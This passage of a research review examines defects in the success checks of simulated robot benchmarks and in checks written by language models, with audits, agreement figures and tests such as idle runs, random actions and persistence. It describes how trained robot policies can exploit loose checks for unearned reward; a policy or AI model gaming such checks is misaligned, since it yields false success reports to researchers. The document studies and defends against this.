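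The agent proposed 568 states, and the check returned the predicted verdict in 183 of them. Review and the removal of duplicates left 61 defects. On RoboTwin 2.0, the 91 candidates that reached review consisted of 31 distinct defects, one repeat, 37 states that could exist only if the program teleported an object, 19 claims that the pictures contradicted or that concerned a reasonable success, and 3 claims that the pictures did not show. Relying only on code reading and a matching verdict would therefore have overstated the number of defects about threefold. The search took an average of 18 minutes and $0.78 in model calls per task.

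Two people then independently examined all 61 reported defects, and both confirmed every one. This is good evidence that the defects are real, though the annotators looked at pictures the pipeline had produced rather than exploring the scenes themselves. They also checked a random sample of 50 rejected candidates and found no real defects. This is weaker evidence that the rejections were correct, because finding none in 50 is still compatible with a true defect rate of up to about 6% among the rejected candidates.

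Nobody measured recall, the share of all existing defects that the search found, and the search may well have missed some. The total of 568 is exactly four per task, so the agent used its full allowance on every task and might have found more with a larger one. In the 385 cases without the predicted verdict, some guesses were presumably wrong, but in others the agent may have failed to create a state that would have exposed a real fault. The 49 tasks in 142, or 35%, are best read as a lower bound on how many tasks have at least one fault, not as the rate at which the checks give a wrong verdict.

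### Faults on the other side of the comparison

A manual audit helps show how much the search left out, and how correct checking code can still disagree with the instruction. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with the odd finding that some methods that speed up a robot policy by approximating its computation scored higher than the original policy. They plotted the paths of objects and grippers against the region each check accepts, and watched videos when a plot looked suspicious. They then searched for the same faults in other tasks. They found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations across seven benchmarks, including RoboTwin, RoboCasa, LIBERO and two variants of LIBERO.

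Only nine of the 22 bugs are mismatches between the instruction, the check and the demonstrations. Six concern how the task is set up, and seven concern whether researchers can reproduce a scene or a verdict. The total is therefore not comparable with SimAudit's 61.

The two audits sometimes describe different faults in the same task, which suggests that neither search was complete. For a task of putting bread in a skillet, Song and colleagues report that the check never requires the robot to release the bread. Chen and colleagues report that some instructions name the left arm while the demonstrations use the right, and that the check doesn't test which arm the robot uses. For a task of putting bottles in a bin, Song and colleagues again report that the check doesn't require release. In the manual audit, the fault is that the check passes if the robot knocks a bottle off the table and it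 rolls into the bin.

In several of the nine mismatches, either the instruction or the check could be wrong. In RoboTwin's *Handover Block*, one instruction is only to grab the red block with the left arm, but the check requires the robot to pass the block to the other arm, place it on a pad and let go. The demonstrations also include these steps. The check probably reflects the task its designers intended, and the model-written instruction omits most of it. Chen and colleagues changed the check here, but in a task that involves arranging blocks by size, they kept the check and made the instruction more explicit. SimAudit always treats the instruction as correct, so it counts any such mismatch as a defect in the check.

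The robot can also receive the wrong instruction even though someone wrote the right one. In LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO with altered tasks, one check requires the stove to be off, but the robot is told to turn it on because the program that loads the task took the instruction from an old file name. Fixing faults in LIBERO-PRO raised the original policy's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% on one group of tasks. In RoboCasa's *ArrangeDrinkware*, the objects could start on the same counter they were supposed to be moved to, so the task was already complete. Once Chen and colleagues excluded such scenes, one policy's success rate fell from 20% to zero. In some other RoboCasa tasks, reloading a successful scene could produce a failure because the check still used target positions from a different scene.

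Even the simulator's contact data can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues traced violent ejections in RoboTwin to its physics engine, PhysX, which computed overlaps of about 2 cm between objects and container walls that were not touching, then pushed them apart in a single step. On five container tasks, 40 of the 44 failures of a policy called LingBot-VA included such an ejection. A check may therefore be correct that a can is outside its basket even though the robot had placed it inside. Song and colleagues also found that the checks in three RoboTwin tasks, which involve pressing a bell, an alarm clock or a stapler, accept contact registered across an air gap of up to 2 cm.

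### The effect on scores

To find out how often these faults affect real policies, Song and colleagues repaired the checks and compared the original and repaired versions on the same episodes. The repaired checks measure forces between the fingers and the object instead of reading the gripper command. They require every condition the instruction states and no others, and the conditions must hold for one second. To guard against making the tasks too hard, the team confirmed that the repaired checks accept 1,233 episodes of scripted demonstrations.

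| Benchmark | Tasks | Policies | Verdicts changed, by policy | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | 5 | 3.1% to 5.6% | −3.9 to −2.7 points |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with a known defect | 6 | 0% to 6.1% | −3.8 to 0 points |
| RoboDojo | 11 with a known defect | 6 | 0.9% to 9.1% | +0.9 to +9.1 points |

The ranking of the policies did not change on any benchmark. The largest effect was 9.1%, for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo. This was ten episodes out of 110, all from tasks already known to have a defect, so the effect over all 42 tasks would probably be smaller. But it brought VPP within one episode of the leading policy, so the ranking looks rather fragile.

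Averages also hide large effects on single tasks. On the bell task, the repaired check lowered the success rate of the policy X-VLA from 95% to 20%. π0.5's rate fell to zero because its gripper stopped above the bell, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. On the stapler-and-mat task, Evo-1 went from no successes to succeeding in most episodes.

The number of defects from a cause is a poor guide to how many false acceptances it produces. Gripper commands account for 15 of RoboTwin 2.0's 31 defects. Yet of the 175 false acceptances that the repairs corrected across the five policies there, 92 came from pressing without touching, 50 from successes that did not last, and only 15 from reading a gripper command as a grasp. This is partly because the policies kept running after the original check had passed. A robot that received credit too early could still open its fingers and finish the job,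 and the repaired check would then accept it too. The team tested ten cases in which the original check had passed while the gripper still held the object, and in all ten the object ended up in the correct place once the fingers had time to open.

The manual audit found cases where correcting the check reversed the ranking of policies. In RoboTwin's *Place Shoe*, the check required the toe to point a particular way, although the instruction asked only for the shoe to be on the mat. Removing that requirement raised the original policy's success rate from 65% to 74%, and that of one accelerated version from 68% to 69%. For the bottles and the bin, Chen and colleagues added a test that the gripper had been above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before a bottle entered it. The original policy stayed at 24%, while the three accelerated versions, which had scored between 26% and 28%, fell to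 22%.

In a scanning task, changing only the tolerance reversed the ranking of two policies. At 25 mm, the original policy had a success rate of 31% and an accelerated version had 36%. At 50 mm, the rates were 58% and 50%. The instruction gives no tolerance, so neither ranking is more correct than the other.

These reversals are compatible with the stable order in SimAudit. Chen and colleagues compared close variants of one policy on individual tasks, and chose several of those tasks because the scores looked odd. The gaps between variants were small enough for one fault to reverse them, and chance may account for some of the change. Song and colleagues compared averages over many tasks, for policies that were mostly further apart.

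### Which faults a model is likely to repeat

Neither audit examined model-written checks, so what follows is an inference from the information a model is given. In *SEES* (2026), a system that adapts a robot policy after failures, a script fills a prompt with the task's instruction, the names of the relevant objects and fixtures, and documentation for functions that read the simulator state. A language model then writes the success check. RoboGen's prompt contains similar material, plus worked examples.

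Proxy signals seem very likely to carry over to checks written by language models. If the documentation describes a function as reporting whether the gripper is open, but the function returns the last command, nothing in the prompt would reveal the difference, so better reasoning by the model would not help much. A person who relied on the same documentation would make the same mistake, but might notice it when watching the robot.

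The same applies to loose geometric checks. Functions that return centers and bounding boxes encourage checks that compare the two, as in RoboGen's trash can example. If all generated tasks shared a predicate for "inside", they would all use its tolerance, as tasks built on RoboCasa365's helpers do.

Missing conditions probably concern either the final state, such as releasing an object, or how the robot moves, such as shaking a bottle or using a particular arm. A capable model can go through an instruction phrase by phrase, so it may be less likely than a hurried programmer to forget a condition on the final state. Conditions on movement are harder to test, so the model may instead test the closest condition it can, such as whether the bottle is off the table.

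There are reasons to expect unstated requirements in model-written checks and reasons not to. In *Place Shoe*, the check and the scripted demonstrations share the same toe direction, and the person who wrote the check may well have had the demonstration in mind. A model that has seen no demonstration cannot copy its final pose. But it still has to choose numbers that the instruction leaves open, such as RoboGen's single acceptable point for a can of soda. Worked examples can also introduce unstated requirements. Ha and colleagues gave GPT-3 a washing-machine example in which the door must be closed again, which would count as an unstated requirement under SimAudit's definition.

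Whether a momentary success counts depends more on the surrounding program than on who or what wrote the check. A model usually writes a function that tests the current state, and the evaluation loop determines whether one passing state is enough. When *SEES* compared generated checks with official ones, it confirmed a success only after three consecutive passing states. This removes the briefest false successes, but a slowly toppling stack could still pass.

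Model-written checks may also contain cruder errors that are nearly absent from the audited benchmarks. If a hand-written check tested for a closed drawer when the task was to open it, the check would reject the scripted demonstration, and its author would probably notice. A newly generated check may never have been run on a demonstration. RoboGen's rewards for folding and unfolding a chair were reversed in this way, an error that does not fit well under any of the five causes.

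## How often model-written checks are wrong

The closest figure here to an error rate for a recent model's success checks is 4.1% of episodes, from the robot-adaptation system *SEES*. It applies to existing benchmark tasks, which already had a reference check written by people, rather than to tasks that a model invented. Studies of generated tasks have used looser measures, such as a language model's opinion of the code or a person's opinion of a picture.

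The error rate of model-written checks also depends on whether it is measured per task, per episode or per simulation step. Suppose a check for putting a can in a basket also accepts a can lying beside the basket. A per-task count records this check as faulty regardless of how the policy behaves. The per-episode error rate could be zero for a policy that never drops the can there and 30% for one that sometimes does. The per-step rate also depends on how long the can lies there before the episode ends.

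### Agreement with official checks

The *SEES* test used 18 short kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a check for each task from its instruction and the simulator's documentation. The robot policy GR00T N1.5 attempted each task 50 times, and the team ran both the generated check and the official one on every state of those 900 attempts.

| Measure | Result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
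| Frame accuracy | 97.8% | All states, with the two checks returning the same verdict |
| Recall | 96.4% | States the official check accepts, with the generated check also accepting |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.2% | The average of recall and the matching figure for states the official check refuses |
| Episode agreement | 95.9% | Episodes, with the same final outcome |
| Exact agreement | 13 of 18 | Tasks, with the same outcome in all 50 episodes |

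The percentages are averages over tasks. Each task has 50 episodes, so 95.9% agreement means the model-written checks disagreed with the official ones on 37 of the 900 episodes. All 37 must be in the five tasks without exact agreement, which have 250 episodes in total. The checks for those five tasks therefore disagreed on about 15% of episodes on average.

The errors are concentrated in a few tasks and absent from the rest, so the 4.1% average does not mean that every task has a small amount of noise. The sample is also effectively 18 checks rather than 900 episodes. Five of the 18 checks were wrong, which is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 51%.

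The figures for single states show which way the checks differ. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of officially refused states that the generated check also refuses. So

specificity = 2 × 98.2% − 96.4% = 100.0%.

Because of rounding, the value could be as low as 99.85%. The calculation assumes that every task had some successful states, so that all the averages cover the same 18 tasks. If so, the generated checks almost never accepted a state that the official check rejected. In more than nine in ten of the states where the two checks disagreed, the official check accepted the state and the generated check rejected it.

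False rejections probably explain many of the 37 disagreements over whole episodes, but the published averages do not show how many. A failed episode counts as a success after three wrongly accepted states in a row, so 111 such states could account for all 37 disagreements. If the episodes ran for 720 steps, as they do in the team's training runs, 111 states would be less than 0.02% of the total, too few to show up in the rounded figures. Some of the wrongly rejected states may also have made no difference to the outcome. For example, a check that requires the robot to let go of an object would reject the first successful states but still reach the same final verdict.

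### What agreement leaves out

The official checks have defects too, and nearly all of those that Song and colleagues found cause false acceptances. If a generated check leaves out the same condition as the official one, the two agree and the comparison counts both as correct. This could easily happen when they rely on the same simulator functions. If a generated check tests a condition missing from the official one, it may be right when the two disagree. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 4.1%.

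The near-perfect specificity needs the same caution, because it was measured against checks that are themselves known to be loose. The generated checks hardly ever accepted an attempt that those checks rejected, but there may still be many failed attempts that both accepted.

There are three further reasons not to apply the figure to generated tasks. First, the tasks behind the figure already had settled instructions and working scenes, so GPT-5.6 Sol could only get the check wrong. In a system like RoboGen, the model may also have written a vague instruction, and there is no official check to settle what it means.

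Second, RoboCasa has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.6 Sol's training data may have included official checks for these tasks or similar ones. If so, its checks would be more likely to match the official ones here than on a new task.

Third, the comparison covers only states that GR00T N1.5 reached. That policy had learned from human demonstrations, not from the generated checks, and succeeded in 47.2% of episodes on these tasks. Training on a check reinforces any behavior that passes it, so a trained policy could routinely exploit a loophole that an ordinary policy hits once in a hundred episodes.

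*SEES* trains policies with generated checks as the only source of reward, then tests them on the benchmark. After three rounds of training, GR00T N1.5's success rate rose from 47.2% to 55.7% on the 18 short tasks, and from 9.5% to 13.1% on longer tasks that the system used to choose what to practice. A second policy, RLDX-1, improved from 66.4% to 70.3% on the short tasks and from 17.6% to 21.8% on the longer ones. These gains are some indirect evidence that the generated checks did not mostly reward loopholes. Measuring how much the remaining errors hurt training would require a comparison with policies trained on official checks.

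The checks used in training also covered somewhat different tasks from those in the agreement test. *SEES* splits a long task into steps, such as placing a drumstick in a bowl. Many of these steps have no counterpart among the benchmark's short tasks, so there may be no official check to compare the model-written one with.

### Reading the code and looking at pictures

For generated tasks, having a language model read the code or showing people the scene can substitute for a reference check. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same tasks, and the results differed widely.

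RoboPlayground creates block-arrangement tasks, such as spelling "ROBOT" with letter cubes, from ordinary language. A language model writes the scene and the success function. The team compared it with GenSim and with Cursor, an AI code editor, on ten test cases. Cursor received the same underlying code and instructions for using it, but not RoboPlayground's modules for generating and validating tasks.

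To score the code, a program extracted the success function and gave it to a language model along with the task description. The model was prompted to identify missing conditions, unnecessary conditions and faulty logic, and to give an alignment score from 0 to 100. It did not run the code. For the human judgment, people looked at images of the starting scene and the goal configuration, then judged whether the scene matched the description and whether the goal was physically plausible.

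| Measure | RoboPlayground | Cursor | GenSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Simulation runs for 10 steps without crashing | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Alignment score, out of 100 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 38.8 |
| People approve the images | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The two judgments differ partly because an image shows a single state, while a success function has to classify every possible state as success or failure. Suppose the goal image shows five cubes that spell "ROBOT". A function that tests only whether the right letters are in a straight line would also accept "TOBOR", and one that requires gaps of exactly 1 cm would reject many correct arrangements. A person looking at the image would approve the task in both cases, but a careful reader of the code could find either fault.

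The language model can also be wrong about the code. RoboPlayground averaged 73.5, below the minimum of 80 for "aligned" in the model's prompt, even though people approved all ten test cases. Some of the lost points may reflect real faults that the images don't show, and others may reflect harmless extra conditions or misreadings. An opinion based on the code alone deserves at least as much doubt as SimAudit's candidates did before review.

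RoboPlayground's own ablation study, which switches parts of the system on and off, gives a further reason for doubt. With all validation off, only 12% of tasks passed a test that requires the code to run and the success function to return true in the goal configuration. Yet the alignment score was 71.1, only slightly below the full system's 73.6.

People did not notice this problem either. They approved 96.2% of the tasks with validation off, probably because a separate program that sets up the finished arrangement produced the goal images. They did notice other problems. In one partial version of the feature that handles follow-up requests, human approval fell from 100% to 76.9%, while the alignment score fell only from 73.8 to 72.5. Across all the versions, the score stayed between 70.5 and 74.0.

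An alignment score of 73.5 is an average that very different sets of checks could produce. Ten checks that each contain one unnecessary condition could average 73.5. So could seven perfect checks and three almost useless ones, which would be a much worse result for anyone training a robot. The missing 26.5 points are therefore not the percentage of checks that are faulty, or of episodes in which the checks return the wrong verdict.

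### How much ten test cases can show

The uncertainty is also large. Wang and colleagues give approval rates of 80 ± 24.8% for Cursor and 70 ± 28.4% for GenSim, and describe the second number as a standard deviation. But these numbers match the usual formula for a 95% margin of error with ten cases:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10),

where p is the share approved. For p = 0.8, this gives 24.8 percentage points. The results must therefore be ten, eight and seven approvals out of ten.

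For RoboPlayground, the same formula gives a margin of zero, which is misleading. Ten approvals out of ten are still compatible with a true approval rate of about 72%. A method better suited to small samples gives the following intervals:

| System | Approved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RoboPlayground | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Cursor | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| GenSim | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

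All three overlap, and even the gap between RoboPlayground and GenSim could be due to chance. If three rejections were distributed at random among 20 test cases, all three would belong to the same system about one time in five.

The difference in alignment scores is clearer. The stated margins are 11.1 points for RoboPlayground and 14.0 each for Cursor and GenSim. If these are also 95% margins, RoboPlayground's range of about 62 to 85 overlaps with Cursor's (47 to 75) but not with GenSim's (25 to 53), so the language model's lower rating of GenSim's success conditions is unlikely to be due to chance.

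That rating is still fairly weak evidence about the tasks GenSim was built for. In this comparison, a user describes a GenSim task through its name, which conveys less than a full description. GenSim's target poses and zones are also a poor fit for some of the test cases, which include letter cubes, piles sorted by type and several rounds of changes. A reader who saw only the generated part of a GenSim task might also report conditions as missing when the human-written base class supplies them.

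GenSim's results also show that images can be weak evidence. People approved seven of its test cases, but only six ran for ten steps without crashing, so the code for at least one approved case did not run properly.

### When one model writes and judges

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 812 tasks, which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote for 59 simulated tabletop scenes. o1 built each success check by combining predicates from RoboLab's library. A program then extracted the instructions and success conditions, and o1 judged whether the conditions would correctly evaluate the task as described.

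It rated 76% of the tasks aligned, 23% partially aligned and about 1% misaligned. The results varied considerably with the instruction's topic.

| Kind of instruction | Aligned | Partially aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, such as "and" or "or" | 91% | 9% |
| Sorting | 86% | 14% |
| Recognizing objects | 85% | 15% |
| Spatial relations | 80% | 17% |
| Semantics | 72% | 27% |
| Counting | 60% | 38% |
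| Color | 57% | 40% |

Each row covers 116 tasks, so the difference between color and conjunctions is far too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues attribute the low result for color to the difficulty of linking color words to particular objects. If the instruction is to put the red objects in a bin, the model has to identify which names in the catalog refer to red objects. If it misses one, the check will pass too early. Counting probably causes similar trouble, since "put two cubes in the bowl" should allow any two cubes, but a check may name two specific ones.

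A predicate library does not prevent these errors, because the model still chooses which objects to test and how many must pass. These results suggest that the choice of objects deserves more attention during review than the geometry.

The verdicts are closer to an error rate than RoboPlayground's scores are, because each one is about whether the check would work. But they may overstate how many checks work, because if o1 misread an instruction while writing a check, it could misread it the same way while judging. The tasks in each scene also used only 29% of the available predicates on average, which Yang and colleagues think helped keep the scores high. A model that used the other predicates too might make more mistakes.

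Some verdicts may also be too harsh. "Partially aligned" could describe a check that often fails or one with an odd but harmless condition, and the percentages do not separate the two. The judge's unknown reliability is a much larger source of uncertainty than random sampling, which adds only about 3 percentage points with 812 tasks.

RoboLab also reports a mean alignment score of 0.91 out of 1, which can't be compared directly with RoboPlayground's 73.5 out of 100. RoboLab's score includes how clearly the instruction is worded and whether a robot could physically do the task, neither of which concerns the accuracy of the check. The two systems also had different tasks and judging prompts.

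Yang and colleagues recommend that users review the generated tasks. Their main benchmark, RoboLab-120, contains separate tasks that people made, so the 76% figure does not apply to it.

### Ratings of what the robot did

A person watching the robot can avoid some of these problems by judging whether it did the task rather than whether the code looks right. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this kind of judgment in *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*. They considered hard-coded success functions too limited, so they gave a vision-language model the task description and eight images from a video of the robot. The model rated how fully the robot had completed the task.

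Researchers compared model ratings with human ratings for ten published tasks from RoboGen and GenSim. GPT-4V came closest to the human ratings, while two open models, Cambrian and LLaVA 1.6, did not match them. The researchers measured the match by dividing the correlation between the two sets of ratings by their average difference. A higher score means a closer match, but it does not translate into a share of wrong judgments.

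More importantly, this tested the visual judge, not the generated success checks. In one example, the robot was told to move a stick into a green bin but left it on top of the bin, and the visual judge gave a completion score of 2.4 out of 10. If the task's own check passed, that was a false acceptance, but if it failed, the check was right and only the robot's behavior was at fault. The rating alone is not enough to tell which happened.

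Low scores can also result from errors by the model doing the scoring. GenSim scored poorly on task completion, which Chen and colleagues attribute largely to the vision-language model's trouble with images taken from above. Those scores are therefore not evidence that GenSim's target poses were wrong.

The study contains a hint that generated tasks improve as models do. When Chen and colleagues reran RoboGen's released code, the new tasks scored higher on completion than the published ones, even though the published ones had gone through extra filtering. They credit newer models, which among other things wrote more reasonable objectives for the robot. These models may well write better checks too, since RoboGen's model writes the objective and the check in the same function, but the study did not measure this.

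### The measurements compared

The table also includes the assessment of GPT-3's conditions by Ha and colleagues, who designed the tasks themselves.

| Study | Author of the checks | Reference | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SEES* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official RoboCasa365 checks | Episodes with the same outcome | 95.9% |
| *SEES* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official RoboCasa365 checks | Tasks with the same outcome in every episode | 13 of 18 |
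| Ha and colleagues | GPT-3 | The team's own assessment | Correct success conditions | 91.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, *RoboPlayground* | RoboPlayground, Cursor, GenSim | A language model reading the code | Average alignment score out of 100 | 73.5, 61.1, 38.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, *RoboPlayground* | RoboPlayground, Cursor, GenSim | People viewing two images | Approved test cases | 10, 8 and 7 of 10 |
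| Yang and colleagues | o1 | o1 reading the conditions | Tasks with a verdict of "aligned" | 76% |
| Chen and colleagues | RoboGen and GenSim | Human ratings of the robot's behavior | Match between visual and human ratings | No rate for the checks |

None of these studies reports separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection for tasks that a model invented. To measure them, people would have to judge a sample of both accepted and rejected episodes without knowing the check's result. If about 5% of accepted episodes were actually failures, estimating that share to within 2 percentage points would take roughly 450 accepted episodes. The sample would also need to cover many tasks, because episodes of the same task tend to share the same fault.

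The studies also don't show how the error rate changes once a policy has trained on a generated check. *SEES* compared verdicts before such training and reported only benchmark scores afterward. Repeating the comparison on the trained policies would show whether they had learned to exploit any differences between the checks.

These figures also don't show whether models write worse checks than people do. Song and colleagues found a fault in 35% of tasks with hand-written checks, and the *SEES* checks disagreed with the official ones on 28% of tasks. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because SimAudit searched for any state that could make a check give the wrong result, while *SEES* counted disagreements during ordinary attempts. A fair comparison would apply the same search to both kinds of check on the same tasks.

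## Checks that pass when little or nothing was done

Some false acceptances are near misses, such as a drawer that the robot leaves slightly open. Others happen when the robot has hardly touched the scene. In those cases, a high success rate is no evidence that the robot can do the task, and a policy trained on the check can be rewarded without learning it.

The check's condition may be true before the robot moves. It may also become true when objects settle, when the robot bumps into them, or when a learning algorithm finds a shortcut. A check that avoids one of these problems can still have another, so developers need more than one test.

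### Examples from generated tasks

In RoboGen's trash-can task, two of the conditions, an empty gripper and a closed lid, can already be true before the robot moves. Neither condition is a mistake in itself, because the robot should have picked up the trash and opened the lid before the code tests them.

Sometimes a check passes because something other than the robot moves the objects. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework from Holiday Robotics, uses language models to help build simulated factory tasks and the code that scores them. In one task, the robot takes crates from a pallet and puts them upright on a running conveyor belt, which carries them into an X-ray tunnel. A job starts when a crate is in a marked region on the pallet and ends when the crate enters the tunnel. When the team deliberately widened the marked region to cover the whole hall, the code counted four completed jobs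 in 60 seconds, although the robot did nothing. Presumably, crates that were already on the belt now counted as new jobs. A language model that chose too large a region would cause the same problem.

A check can also let a learning robot pass without doing the task. *Video2Policy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a check that GPT-4o wrote for lifting a card off a table. It passes when the card's center is higher above the table than half the card's longest side, which is 4.3 cm for a card the size of a bank card. The center of such a card is about 5.1 cm up when the card stands on one corner, so a robot could pass by flicking the card so that it tumbles over a corner. When GPT-4o compared this check with a version that requires a height of 20 cm and a speed below 1 cm per second, it preferred the stricter version.

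### How a loose tolerance adds up

A simple calculation shows how easily an object can end up in an accepted position by accident. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a robot drops an object at a random point on a table of 30 by 50 cm, and the check accepts any point within 5 cm of a target that is well away from the edges. The chance of passing is the area of the accepted circle divided by the area of the table:

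π × 5² / (30 × 50) ≈ 5.2%.

If the robot tries ten times, and each drop is independent of the others, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.052)¹⁰ ≈ 42%.

The tolerances in the following table are the ones GenSim uses by default, for ropes and for bowls.

| Tolerance | One drop | Ten drops | Fifty drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 cm | 0.8% | 8% | 34% |
| 5 cm | 5.2% | 42% | 93% |

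Retries matter because in systems like that of Ha and colleagues, the robot repeats a sub-task until the generated check passes or time runs out. Real drops are not uniform, though, because a robot usually lets go near the place it was aiming for. A pass is therefore more likely than in the calculation if the robot was aiming at roughly the right place, and less likely if it was not. Round objects also roll, and some fall off the table. The attempts are not independent either, because Ha and colleagues do not reset the scene between them. If an object rolls out of reach, every later attempt will probably fail too.

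For training data, the ratio of accidental to proper successes matters more than the number of retries. If each attempt has a 10% chance of doing the task properly and a 5% chance of passing by accident, one third of the passes will be accidental, however many retries the robot gets. If the chance of a proper success is only 1%, five in six passes will be accidental. Loose checks therefore do the most harm on difficult tasks, where retries are also most useful.

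An accidental pass can be correct. If the instruction was only to move a block to a certain spot, a block that bounces there satisfies it. But if the instruction was to place the block gently or put it in a bowl, the pass is a false acceptance. In either case, the recorded motion is a poor demonstration for another policy to imitate.

### Running the check on the starting states

The easiest test is to create many starting states, run the check on each and require it to return false. This catches a reversed condition, such as a check for a closed drawer when the task is to open one. It also catches targets that overlap with objects' starting positions.

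Testing one starting state is rarely enough. If the scene code places the object at random on the table from the calculation above, about 5% of episodes start with the object already within 5 cm of the target. A developer would need to test 56 random starts to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. *HolidayFactory 1.0* instead tests its starting conditions with every object at its normal position, then at each corner of the range over which positions can vary. Testing the corners is good for finding objects that start too far out, but it could miss a target in the middle of the range.

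For sub-tasks, the test has to use states from the start of the sub-task. RoboGen's "gripper holds nothing" condition would return true in the initial scene, so testing it there would reject a reasonable condition. *SEES* avoids this problem by recording the simulator state just before each sub-task in earlier attempts, restoring these states for training, and dropping any that already pass the generated check.

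Dropping states is sensible when the sub-task is already complete, for example because a door is already open, but it can also hide a faulty check. If the instruction is to put a drumstick in a bowl and the check also accepts a drumstick lying beside the bowl, the program will drop the states where the drumstick starts beside the bowl. The policy then trains on the remaining states with the same faulty check and can learn to put the drumstick beside the bowl. A check that passes on every restored state is easy to spot because no states remain, but one that passes on a third of them is harder to notice because it only makes the pool smaller.

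The starting-state test also depends on whether the check correctly identifies the state of the scene. RoboGen's eyeglasses start out unfolded, but a check that looks for the joint's upper limit would return false, so the test would not reveal that the robot had nothing left to do.

When a model writes both the success check and the code that places the objects, it may make the task easier than intended even if the check is false at the start. Ye and colleagues call this "reset cheating" and looked for it by running two competing methods, RoboGen and Eureka, with the placement code from Video2Policy. If that code had made the tasks easier, both methods should have improved. Across three tasks, RoboGen's average success rate went from 33% to 30% and Eureka's from 61% to 62%. This is fairly good evidence against unusually easy starts in those three tasks, but it does not test whether the checks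 were false at the start.

### Running the scene with an idle robot

The next step is to simulate a whole episode in which the robot does nothing, and to run the check at every timestep. This catches conditions that become true when an object settles, a door swings shut or a conveyor moves. The developer has to choose an action that keeps the robot still. For many robot arms, an action of zero does this, but if actions are target positions, zero may send the arm across the table.

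*HolidayFactory 1.0* uses three tests. A static test looks for invalid definitions without running the simulator. A reset test runs four seconds of physics and requires the crates to meet the starting condition and keep meeting it. An idle test then runs the full episode with no robot action. The team measured these tests by deliberately changing a working evaluation of the conveyor task, and the table shows six of the changes.

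| Change | Rejected by |
|---|---|
| Success requires 0 completed jobs instead of 1 | Static test |
| Starting region no longer includes the crate | Reset test |
| Starting region covers the whole hall | Idle test |
| Starting region shrinks to a slab 0.2 mm thick | None |
| Allowed tilt rises from 10° to 45° | None |
| Allowed tilt falls from 10° to 1° | None |

Only the idle test found the fault with the whole hall. With the first change, a robot that does nothing would succeed, because it has completed zero jobs. The team expected the idle test to catch this, but a simple rule that the required number of jobs must be positive caught it earlier and without any simulation.

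No test caught the changes to the tilt limit. With a limit of 45°, a robot could leave a crate leaning badly and still succeed. An idle run never produces this fault because the robot has to move the crate first. The tests also can't check the limit against the tilt the task's writer intended. The team chose these changes by hand, so the results show which kinds of fault each test can find but don't give a detection rate.

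The team also ran the tests on checks that models had written. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna each wrote three checks for moving a single crate. Six of the 12 passed all the tests at the first attempt. After the models received the test results and could revise their checks, all 12 passed. The team then ran each check on 15 recordings, four of successful attempts and 11 of failures. Of the 180 verdicts, 21 were wrong, the same number as before the revisions.

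Nine of the errors were false acceptances by the evaluations from the two larger GPT models and Claude. The other 12 were false rejections by GPT-6 Luna's evaluations, which rejected every successful recording. A check that always returns false will pass both the starting-state test and the idle test, so another test is needed that requires the check to accept a completed task. All 15 recordings came from one task, so the errors may not be typical of other tasks, but they show that current models can write checks that pass an idle test and still misclassify what the robot did.

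### Trying random actions

A check can be false at the start, stay false while the robot is idle, and still pass after a nudge. A developer can expose such a check by running many episodes with random robot actions and counting how often it returns success. The tests in *HolidayFactory 1.0* and *SEES* do not include this step.

A test needs many random episodes to detect rare accidental passes. If 100 random episodes produce no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and reinforcement learning can find much rarer accidents. Ye and colleagues train in 8,192 simulations at once. If one random episode in a thousand passes by accident, a test of 100 episodes would miss the problem about 90% of the time, while the first round of training would contain about eight such passes. Their training rewards each accidental pass heavily, because it multiplies the success value by 100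 before adding it to the rest of the reward.

How much a random-action test shows also depends on the kind of randomness. Small random joint movements tend to cancel out, so the gripper may never reach the object, and a low pass rate would then be very weak evidence that the check is sound. Random pushes and grasps that start near the object test the check harder, but even these are unlikely to produce a shortcut that takes several steps, such as lifting a tray and tilting it until the object slides into the target region.

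A robot that passes through random movement also doesn't prove that the check is bad. *Video2Policy* includes tasks to push an object to the left and to tip an object over, and a flailing arm could actually complete either task. Someone has to look at the episodes that passed before rejecting the task.

### Requiring success to last

Persistence means a condition has to stay true for some time before it counts. Without it, a robot can get credit for passing through an accepted state. For example, *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, requires a robot to stay at its destination only if the task's check includes that requirement.

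*HolidayFactory 1.0* implements persistence with a counter. Let b be 1 if the condition holds at step t and 0 if it does not. The counter r is then

rₜ = bₜ × (rₜ₋₁ + 1),

and the event occurs when r reaches a chosen number K. A single step where the condition fails sets the counter back to zero. The simulation runs at 60 steps per second, so K = 10 is about 0.17 seconds. *SEES* uses three steps, and Song and colleagues used one second in their repaired checks.

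Such a requirement would exclude the tumbling card, as well as most bounces and brief errors in contact data. It can also strengthen a test of speed. The stricter card check requires the card to be almost still at a height of 20 cm, but a card that the robot throws straight up is almost still at the top of its flight. Its speed stays below 1 cm per second for about 2 milliseconds, which is enough to pass if the simulator runs the check at that moment. Requiring the check to pass on three consecutive steps, at 60 steps per second, would rule this out.

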